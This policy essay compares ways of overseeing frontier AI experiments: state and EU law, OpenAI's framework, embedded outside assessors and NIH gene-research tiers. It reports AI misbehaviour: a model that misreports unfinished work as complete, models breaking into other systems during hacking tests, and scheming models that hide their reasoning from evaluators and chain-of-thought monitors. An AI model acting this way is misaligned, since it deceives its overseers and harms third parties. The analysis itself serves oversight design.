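The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively internally. In effect, the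 law requires a checkpoint before extensive internal use, but the company designs it and decides whether the model passes.

These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper). The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must separately report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

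These duties would reveal little about most of the experiments in the earlier sections. For example, if the four-week training run of the invented software-repair model, which learned to report unfinished jobs as complete, began the day after a quarterly summary, it would end about two months before the next one. The company would have no reason to mention it in that next summary, because false repair reports are far from catastrophic. Anthropic probably would not have had to disclose its real scoring error either, although the error weakened some of the evidence that the company uses to judge catastrophic risks.

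New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois' SB 315 also requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply, which California does not require.

### The European Union's research exemption

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore largely does not cover a training run on an isolated cluster if the model never leaves the company.

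The Act is much less clear about what happens when the company's own staff start using the model for real work. It defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, which suggests that internal deployment can count. But its introductory text describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

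Under that exception, a company can argue that a model running experiments for its researchers is purely internal, while a critic can answer that a model writing the code for next month's commercial release is essential to a product. Some internal use may also fall outside the definition because it refers to use in the Union, and most frontier developers do their research in California.

If a model eventually goes on sale in Europe, some legal duties apply during its development, because the European Commission treats its life as beginning with the large pretraining run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ computing operations, which may come well before training ends. Developers that have signed the code of practice also run the lighter tests at "trigger points" described earlier, and give the Commission's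 AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also calls for independent outside evaluators.

In their paper on internal deployment, Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the American and European rules. The rules' scope is ambiguous, compliance checks happen at single moments while internal systems keep changing, and regulators depend on companies for information. The uncertainty about internal use in Europe illustrates the first gap, and California's quarterly summary has the other two.

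| Duty | When it applies | Type of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: review of risks before extensive internal use | Before wide staff use | A checkpoint that the company designs and runs |
| SB 53: summary of internal-use assessments | Usually every three months | Post-hoc review |
| SB 53: incident report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency | Post-hoc review |
| Illinois' SB 315: independent audit | Every year | Post-hoc review |
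| EU AI Act: notification | Within two weeks of reaching, or expecting to reach, 10²⁵ operations | A threshold that triggers duties but does not stop the work |
| EU code: lighter tests | At trigger points | Post-hoc review on a schedule |
| EU code: report on the model | By release | A checkpoint at release, without a regulator's approval |

None of the duties in the table requires developers to get a regulator's approval before starting an experiment. That is defensible for the thousands of small trials, which are too many for any government office to review. It is harder to defend for a test of a model's hacking ability without safeguards, which may cause damage months before anyone has to report it.

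### How OpenAI applies these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under SB 53 and also summarises OpenAI's approach to safety and security for the EU code. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly, since SB 53 mentions circumvention only as one example of a risk from internal use. If an employee used an unreleased model without safeguards to plan a biological attack, the model would not have circumvented anything, so this part of the framework would not obviously apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its documentation for training runs cover more of its internal work, but the company adopted both voluntarily and can rewrite them.

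OpenAI sorts the abilities of the models it covers into three tiers. In the loss-of-control category, a model reaches the second tier when it matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. A model reaches the third tier when monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they are a fairly weak basis for stopping an experiment.

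If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use "where applicable". It records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This is the closest the framework comes to pre-approval, and OpenAI decides when it applies.

OpenAI's later checks are looser. It "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. It also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but sees no need to if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. That exception could apply quite often at the current pace of releases.

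OpenAI's framework relies mostly on thresholds before release and review after incidents. The hypothetical software-repair run could start, go wrong and finish without triggering either.

### Bills before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of advanced models, but not before experiments. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

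The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach furthest into companies' internal work. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, about the time from Anthropic's first undetected break-in in January 2026 to the middle of 2027.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

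Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model through a remote connection shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage during internal use, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

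Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the more technical argument that evaluators can detect a scheming model in a final test unless two conditions hold. The model must be good enough at judging when to misbehave that it avoids visible misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight. People must also understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

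An earlier snapshot might meet only one of them. Halfway through training, for example, a model might write openly that it is pleasing the scorer to protect some other goal. By the end, it might still be doing this but no longer writing it down. An evaluator who saw only the final model would miss the written evidence.

Apollo Research considers this scenario likely but says it is very uncertain. It also says nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice, so nobody knows the right way to test for one. The case for checking during training doesn't depend entirely on scheming, because Anthropic's scoring error showed up in the training records but, as far as anyone can tell, not in the finished models.

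Apollo proposes three levels of access, in which evaluators could test snapshots, inspect the training data and environments, or review the decisions a developer made when something went wrong. The third covers a problem that even a perfect audit of the scoring code would miss. If staff notice alarming remarks in a model's reasoning, they might add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the company has selected for reasoning that looks good, much as if it had scored the reasoning directly. OpenAI's automatic detector would not catch this, because no scorer was given the chain of thought.

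These assessments can run alongside training, so Apollo expects them not to delay releases. That is plausible if the reviewer only reads and reports. If a developer had to wait for the reviewer's agreement before continuing, the assessment would become a checkpoint and would add time, as any checkpoint does.

Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies adopted them. But it rejects one argument that would help sell them, that outsiders would save developers money by finding broken environments sooner. Apollo thinks developers are already better than outsiders at finding faults that make their models less useful. Outsiders are most needed to find faults that developers have little commercial reason to look for.

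### From short visits to promises of permanent access

An embedded assessor has nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee, and so can look at all of this directly. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI during July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask staff how the company had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set was limited. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

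In September both companies promised much more. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, so that others could verify whether developers follow their stated practices. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

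OpenAI soon began to define the work more closely. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the developer to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

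| Assessor | What it examines | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Some lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
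| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring as well | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A report on released models only, after redactions |

According to the OpenAI announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run and sample the run's snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records. This is broad access to one experiment, but it would not help METR find out that something had gone wrong in a different one.

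### Who controls publication

Apollo Research's assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI controls much of what they can include. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

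A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of information that assessors came inside to get.

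The restriction described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more serious for internal experiments. Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that an internal research model had the same tendencies as the one behind the July break-in, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

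The unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a redacted finding would still reach someone with authority over the company. Transluce will also publish what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will at least know where it could not look.

METR faced a milder form of the same problem with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public version only after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

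### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics thought OpenAI's November terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

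That last condition could discourage an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't trust management to deal with it. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

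Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack until the company dismissed him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms do not meet the promise, but he welcomes the four choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

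The assessors largely agree with the critics on the facts. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a sharper complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said on 4 December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine training, tests and internal use. OpenAI's November announcement divided the work into two stages, so some of the disagreement may be about timing. But if the second stage never happens, Apollo will be unable to answer most of the question it came to investigate.

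OpenAI's terms are at least public enough to debate. Anthropic's promise of an ongoing arrangement is more ambitious. The same details matter for both: which employees assessors may speak to, who decides on further access, and whether assessors may publish findings about unreleased models.

### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle beforehand. They recommend much more than Transluce has obtained for its pilot.

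| Question | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Selected alignment tests |
| How do they get information? | From systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees doing similar work | From a handful of models, past transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
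| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra work after serious incidents or major changes | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce |
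| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One report, on released models only |
| Where can they take an unresolved problem? | To a named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | To OpenAI's executives and the board committee |

How long an assessor stays matters a great deal. Anthropic disclosed exposed reasoning in early February, early April and late May 2026. An assessor who stayed for any six weeks of that period would have been there for at most one disclosure, and could not have checked whether the company's repairs had worked. A continuous assessor could have asked in February whether anyone had searched for other errors of the same kind.

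Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and to report on its progress. Otherwise, a company could host assessors and receive a critical report without changing anything.

### Confidentiality, security and legal risk

Developers have good reason to be cautious about letting assessors in. An assessor who walks around the office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to remember. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data can leave. Technical controls can't make an assessor forget a short secret, so the company has to rely on confidentiality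 agreements to protect it.

Other industries, such as banking, have dealt with similar problems. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices inside the banks they inspect, and can read the banks' systems but not change them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, under a comparable rule, an assessor at an AI company could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to join a competitor.

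Embedding assessors inside the company may improve security. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model from outside needs credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them could gain access to the model. An assessor who uses a company computer in a supervised room avoids that risk. On-site work is therefore more secure than deep remote access in this respect, although giving outsiders no access at all carries the least risk.

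Legal risk is harder to remove. Assessors may create documents that a court can later demand. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

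One proposed remedy, an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before publication, seems mistaken. Developers with the worst findings would be the most likely to use it, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. If such clauses exist, the assessor should be free to announce that the developer has withdrawn.

### How independent an invited guest can be

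OpenAI chose its four assessors, can reject individual members of their staff, decides on requests for more access and will decide whether to invite them back. So an assessor that wants to do a fuller assessment next year has a reason to be agreeable. Transluce has removed one source of pressure by declining payment, but it still depends on OpenAI for the access it needs.

Goodfire is the least independent, at least in this project. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is some evidence of independence. Goodfire's help with finding faults is useful whether or not it is independent, but outsiders should not treat that help as a check on OpenAI's claims.

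The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement but cannot replace a company's internal processes. Internal teams know their systems far better, and few organisations are qualified to assess a frontier developer. Anyone METR sends to one company is unavailable for other work. A few outsiders cannot follow thousands of experiments, so they are probably most useful for checking whether the company's own monitors and reviewers would notice a lapse.

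None of OpenAI's four assessors has a published right to stop an experiment. They can report a problem to executives or the board committee, so their work is review after the fact, even when they are present while a model is training. An assessor who sees a dangerous run has to persuade someone at OpenAI to halt it, and the run continues in the meantime.

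## What each arrangement delays and what it misses

These arrangements differ in who can stop an experiment, how soon anyone notices a lapse and how much they delay the work. The table compares the main ones.

| Arrangement | What starts without approval | What triggers a review | Who can stop the work | Time to detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training environments, before the 2026 freeze | Environments that automatic tools did not flag | A flag, or an alarm during training | Staff | Probably over a month for the scoring error | Little at first, then a freeze of about a month |
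| Anthropic's hacking tests, before July 2026 | The tests in general | Sampling of transcripts afterwards | Staff | About three months, and seven for the oldest break-in | None at first, then a halt to all such tests |
| Booking.com's circuit breaker | Almost every change | A sharp rise in errors in the first three minutes | A program, then the team | One second for a severe failure | Almost none |
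| OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning | Smaller runs | Safety documentation, then monitoring | Senior leaders, staff on call and some automatic stops | 15 minutes in September 2026 | Unpublished for reviews; an 11-day pause after the lapse |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Most work with models below the threshold | A test result | OpenAI's leadership | Unknown for Astra | Three weeks from the Astra warning to the restart of the largest run |
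| Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview | Training, and tests by a small group | A snapshot ready for staff | Research leaders | The worst faults appeared only in staff use | One day |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Everything except capabilities research | None; the wait ends by itself | Anthropic | Not yet known | One to seven days of lost research, if the new model speeds research up by 10% to 100% |
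| OpenAI's outside assessors | Everything they examine | The agreed assignment | Only OpenAI | Not yet known | None |

Detection times are available only for lapses that somebody eventually found, so they make every arrangement look faster at catching lapses than it is. They also depend on the type of fault. Booking.com's program counted errors, whereas none of Anthropic's checks covered what the scoring code could read.

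### An invented company with 200 experiments a week

The real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of approval, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company starts 200 experiments a week, one of which has a serious lapse. If it relies on later review, the lapse continues for 30 days before anyone finds it.

Approval takes two days per experiment, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a lapse in an experiment they review. The company can rank its experiments by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 70% of the lapses. An experiment-day is one experiment waiting for one day, and a lapse-day is one lapse continuing for one day.

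| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Experiment-days of waiting per week | Lapses that get started per week | Lapse-days that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later review only | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Approval for everything | 400 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Approval for the riskiest tenth | 40 | 0.58 | 17.4 |
| No approval, detection in 7 days | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Approval for the riskiest tenth, detection in 7 days | 40 | 0.58 | 4.1 |

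If the company requires advance approval for every experiment, 40% of lapses still get through and run for 30 days each, which leaves 12 lapse-days. If it reviews only the riskiest 20 experiments, it catches 42% of lapses (0.7 × 0.6), so 58% get through.

Requiring approval for only the riskiest tenth of experiments is much more efficient. It removes 12.6 lapse-days and adds 40 experiment-days of waiting, or about three days of waiting for each lapse-day removed. Extending approval to the other 180 experiments removes only another 5.4 lapse-days and adds 360 more experiment-days of waiting, or about 67 for each lapse-day removed.

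Faster detection does better still on this measure, without making anyone wait. It costs money, though, because it takes about 20% extra computing at OpenAI. Detecting a lapse helps only if someone then stops the experiment.

The example leaves out the emergency stops that can follow a late discovery. Suppose the company finds something alarming and blocks all new experiments for 30 days. About 857 experiments come due in that time and wait 15 days on average, for a total of nearly 13,000 experiment-days. Requiring advance approval for every experiment would cause the same total delay over 32 weeks. If approval prevented one such freeze a year, it would save more than half as much waiting time as it causes.

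### When the damage happens at once

Lapse-days are a sensible measure for a training fault that gets worse the longer it runs, but a poor one for a break-in at another company or the release of a dangerous file, where most of the damage may happen in the first hour. For those, the company should count how many lapses start.

The ranking then changes. Requiring advance approval for everything is best, with 0.4 lapses a week, followed by requiring it for only the riskiest tenth, with 0.58. Detection in seven days leaves one lapse a week, the same as detection in 30 days.

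Many lapses do both kinds of damage. Suppose a lapse immediately does as much harm as *F* days of letting it continue, and then runs for *D* more days. The weekly damage is:

damage = lapses started × (F + D)

With these numbers, seven-day detection results in less damage than requiring approval for everything if *F* is below about 8 days, and less than requiring it only for the riskiest tenth if *F* is below about 25 days. Combining approval for the riskiest tenth with seven-day detection results in less damage than requiring approval for everything if *F* is below about 44 days, and involves only a tenth of the waiting. A company that doesn't know how its lapses cause damage could reasonably start with that combination.

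Detection within minutes can also prevent damage that seems immediate. It might have done so in Anthropic's break-ins, where a weekly review would not have helped the victims.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

The case for selective approval depends on sorting experiments accurately by risk. If the tenth rated riskiest contained only 30% of the lapses, reviewing it would leave 24.6 lapse-days instead of 17.4. If the sorting were no better than chance, the same review would leave 28.2, only slightly fewer than 30. Poor sorting is a realistic worry, since OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training and staff use, and the Hugging Face break-in then happened in a test.

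Requiring approval for every experiment avoids the need to sort them, but it prevents lapses only if reviewers sometimes refuse. If they approve every request, the company loses 400 experiment-days a week to delay and still has 30 lapse-days. It may even do worse than with no approval, because staff might watch approved experiments less carefully. With a 60% catch rate, approval would still reduce total harm unless this raised the detection time from 30 days to more than 75. With a 10% catch rate, the limit would be just over 33 days. DORA found that formal approval was not associated with fewer software failures, which is a reason to measure the catch rate before relying on approval.

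The example also overstates the benefit of approval by treating it as independent of later review. A lapse that the first reviewer misses is probably harder to find later too. Suppose 60% of lapses are easy to spot and later review finds them in 10 days, while the other 40% are hard and take 60. The average is still 30 days. But if reviewers catch all the easy lapses and none of the hard ones, approving everything leaves 24 lapse-days (0.4 × 60), twice as many as in the table. Approval then adds 400 experiment-days of waiting to avoid six lapse-days.

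Errors can also repeat across experiments, as with Anthropic's four break-ins, which all came from one supplier's tests. Suppose reviewers have a 40% chance of missing any one lapse. If four experiments have unrelated lapses, the chance that reviewers miss all four is about 2.6% (0.4⁴). If all four use the same faulty software and reviewers make the same mistake each time, the chance is 40%. The average number of missed lapses is the same in both cases, but very bad months are much more common when the errors are shared.

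### When AI runs the experiments

Suppose AI agents raise the number of experiments to 2,000 a week, ten of which have serious lapses, while the reviewers can still handle only 200. The reviewers can no longer approve every experiment in advance, because the queue would grow by 1,800 a week. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes all their time, and 5.8 experiments with serious lapses still start each week. That is nearly six times as many as when the company ran 200 experiments a week and required no advance approval.

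Agents also tend to run experiments in sequence, using each result to choose the next one. Ten three-hour experiments take 30 hours. With a two-day approval before each, they take more than three weeks. A reviewer could instead approve the whole series with limits on the model, data and network access, so that the agents need new approval only to go beyond those limits.

AI could also do the reviewing, which would shorten the queue. But if AI reviewers miss the same problems as the models they check, doubling the number of reviewers might catch very few more.

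Ethics boards for medical research faced a smaller surge early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* found that boards exempted the vast majority of new studies or reviewed them through a faster process, which probably let them concentrate on the rest. Some also held extra meetings or moved pandemic studies to the front of the queue. This is decent evidence that sorting studies lets reviewers cope with a sudden increase in work, but it doesn't show that they sorted every study correctly.

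### Gene research: approval, notice or exemption

American gene research has combined approval in advance with later review for decades. Since 1976, the National Institutes of Health, a government agency that funds medical research, has had guidelines for experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which scientists have joined together or made artificially. The guidelines now have six tiers.

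| What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|
| NIH's director and a local committee approve the experiment first | Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's science policy office and the committee approve it first | Cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin |
| The committee approves it first, along with any other authority whose permission the law or the institution requires | Transferring engineered genes into people in a clinical trial |
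| The committee approves it first | Adding genetic material to a microbe that causes human disease |
| The researcher notifies the committee when the experiment starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards | Work in which every component comes from harmless bacteria or simple organisms such as yeast |
| Nothing: the experiment is exempt | Work with genetic material outside any cell, organism or virus, which nobody has altered to enter cells |

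In the top tier, NIH must also publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment. That delay would be far too long for routine work, but it is tolerable for a few experiments that could make an infection untreatable.

The local committee needs at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to the institution. Members can't review a project they work on or have a financial interest in. By comparison, everyone with a veto over OpenAI's training runs works for OpenAI.

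Notice at the start is the tier with no real equivalent among the AI arrangements. The researcher files a signed form describing the genetic material, the organism that will carry it and the planned containment. Work can begin the same day, so this tier would add no waiting in the invented example. The forms also give the committee a list of the reviews it still has to do, so it can see when one is overdue.

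The guidelines also have rules for experiments that are hard to classify. If an experiment fits one of the top three tiers and a lower one, the rules of the higher tier apply. If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, a committee may not authorise it until NIH has decided how to contain it. But a proposal doesn't have to go through top-tier review if NIH's staff find it equivalent to one the director has already approved.

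Institutions must report significant problems, violations of the guidelines, and significant accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, they must report an accident immediately if it clearly exposed someone in a laboratory at the second of four containment levels. At the two highest levels, a possible exposure is enough. Skipping a required approval is a violation, so an institution must report it even if the experiment did no harm.

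### How well the sorting works

The tiers have a large gap because they apply only to engineered genetic material. They don't cover a researcher who grows a dangerous natural virus without modifying it, although other rules may. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it required approval for new training methods but not for a risky test of an existing model.

The guidelines also don't cover everyone. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that they lack the force of a regulation. Institutions that receive federal funding for this type of research must follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects, but a company without that funding doesn't have to. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, told NIH (2026) that the replacement rules should apply to everyone and become law.

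Some microbiologists complain of too much review. At a meeting between NIH and members of the American Society for Microbiology, participants suggested giving local safety officers more authority over some experiments that now need NIH's approval (NIH, 2026). They also said that some work with toxins was closer to a chemical safety issue, since a toxin can't reproduce.

Institutions don't always follow the rules, either. Stanford University's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the summary of a talk by the ecologist Margaret Race, describes survey data from hundreds of research institutions over four to five years. Race found "serious ongoing problems" with the committees' adherence to the guidelines and called for immediate improvement or a new system. Even sorting every experiment into the right tier would achieve little if the committee responsible for that tier didn't do its work.

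Sorting can also fail because a researcher who doesn't know what is in a sample can't choose the right level of review for it. OpenAI had much the same problem when it underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. In Canada, which has its own rules, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* looked at reported incidents from 2018 to 2022 in which nobody was exposed. The share involving laboratories that had unintentionally possessed or produced a regulated pathogen or toxin ranged from 64% to 86%. These figures leave out experiments that went as planned, so they can't show how often sorting fails.

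Nobody seems to have good figures for that, or for how many dangerous experiments reviewers catch. In 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* called for a national database of American laboratory incidents, including near misses. It argued that serious accidents often result from a series of common mistakes, which people can correct if they hear about them early. The Canadian records suggest that including near misses would provide much more data. Over seven years, 781 people were exposed to a pathogen or toxin, but only 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection as a result.

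In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. The agency planned to issue the final version in the autumn, and the new rules would take effect six months later (NIH, 2026). They would cover natural pathogens as well as engineered ones, and institutions would have to post all incident reports online (NIH comparison, 2026). Institutions would also have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). They could report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH would not use those reports to punish them unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

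All three tiers in the draft require approval before work starts. NIH says it is "removing red tape for low-risk research", which is true for some work, because a single committee member could approve it without waiting for a full meeting. But a laboratory that creates genetically modified mice at the lowest containment level can now start as soon as it files the form, and under the draft it would have to wait for an answer.

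The invented company gives a rough idea of that trade-off. Suppose it already requires approval for the riskiest tenth of its experiments and adds a half-day check by one person for the other 180. This adds 90 experiment-days of waiting a week. If the quick check catches 30% of this group's 0.3 lapses a week, it prevents about 0.09 lapses a week, or one for every 1,000 experiment-days of waiting. Approval for the riskiest tenth prevents one for every 95.
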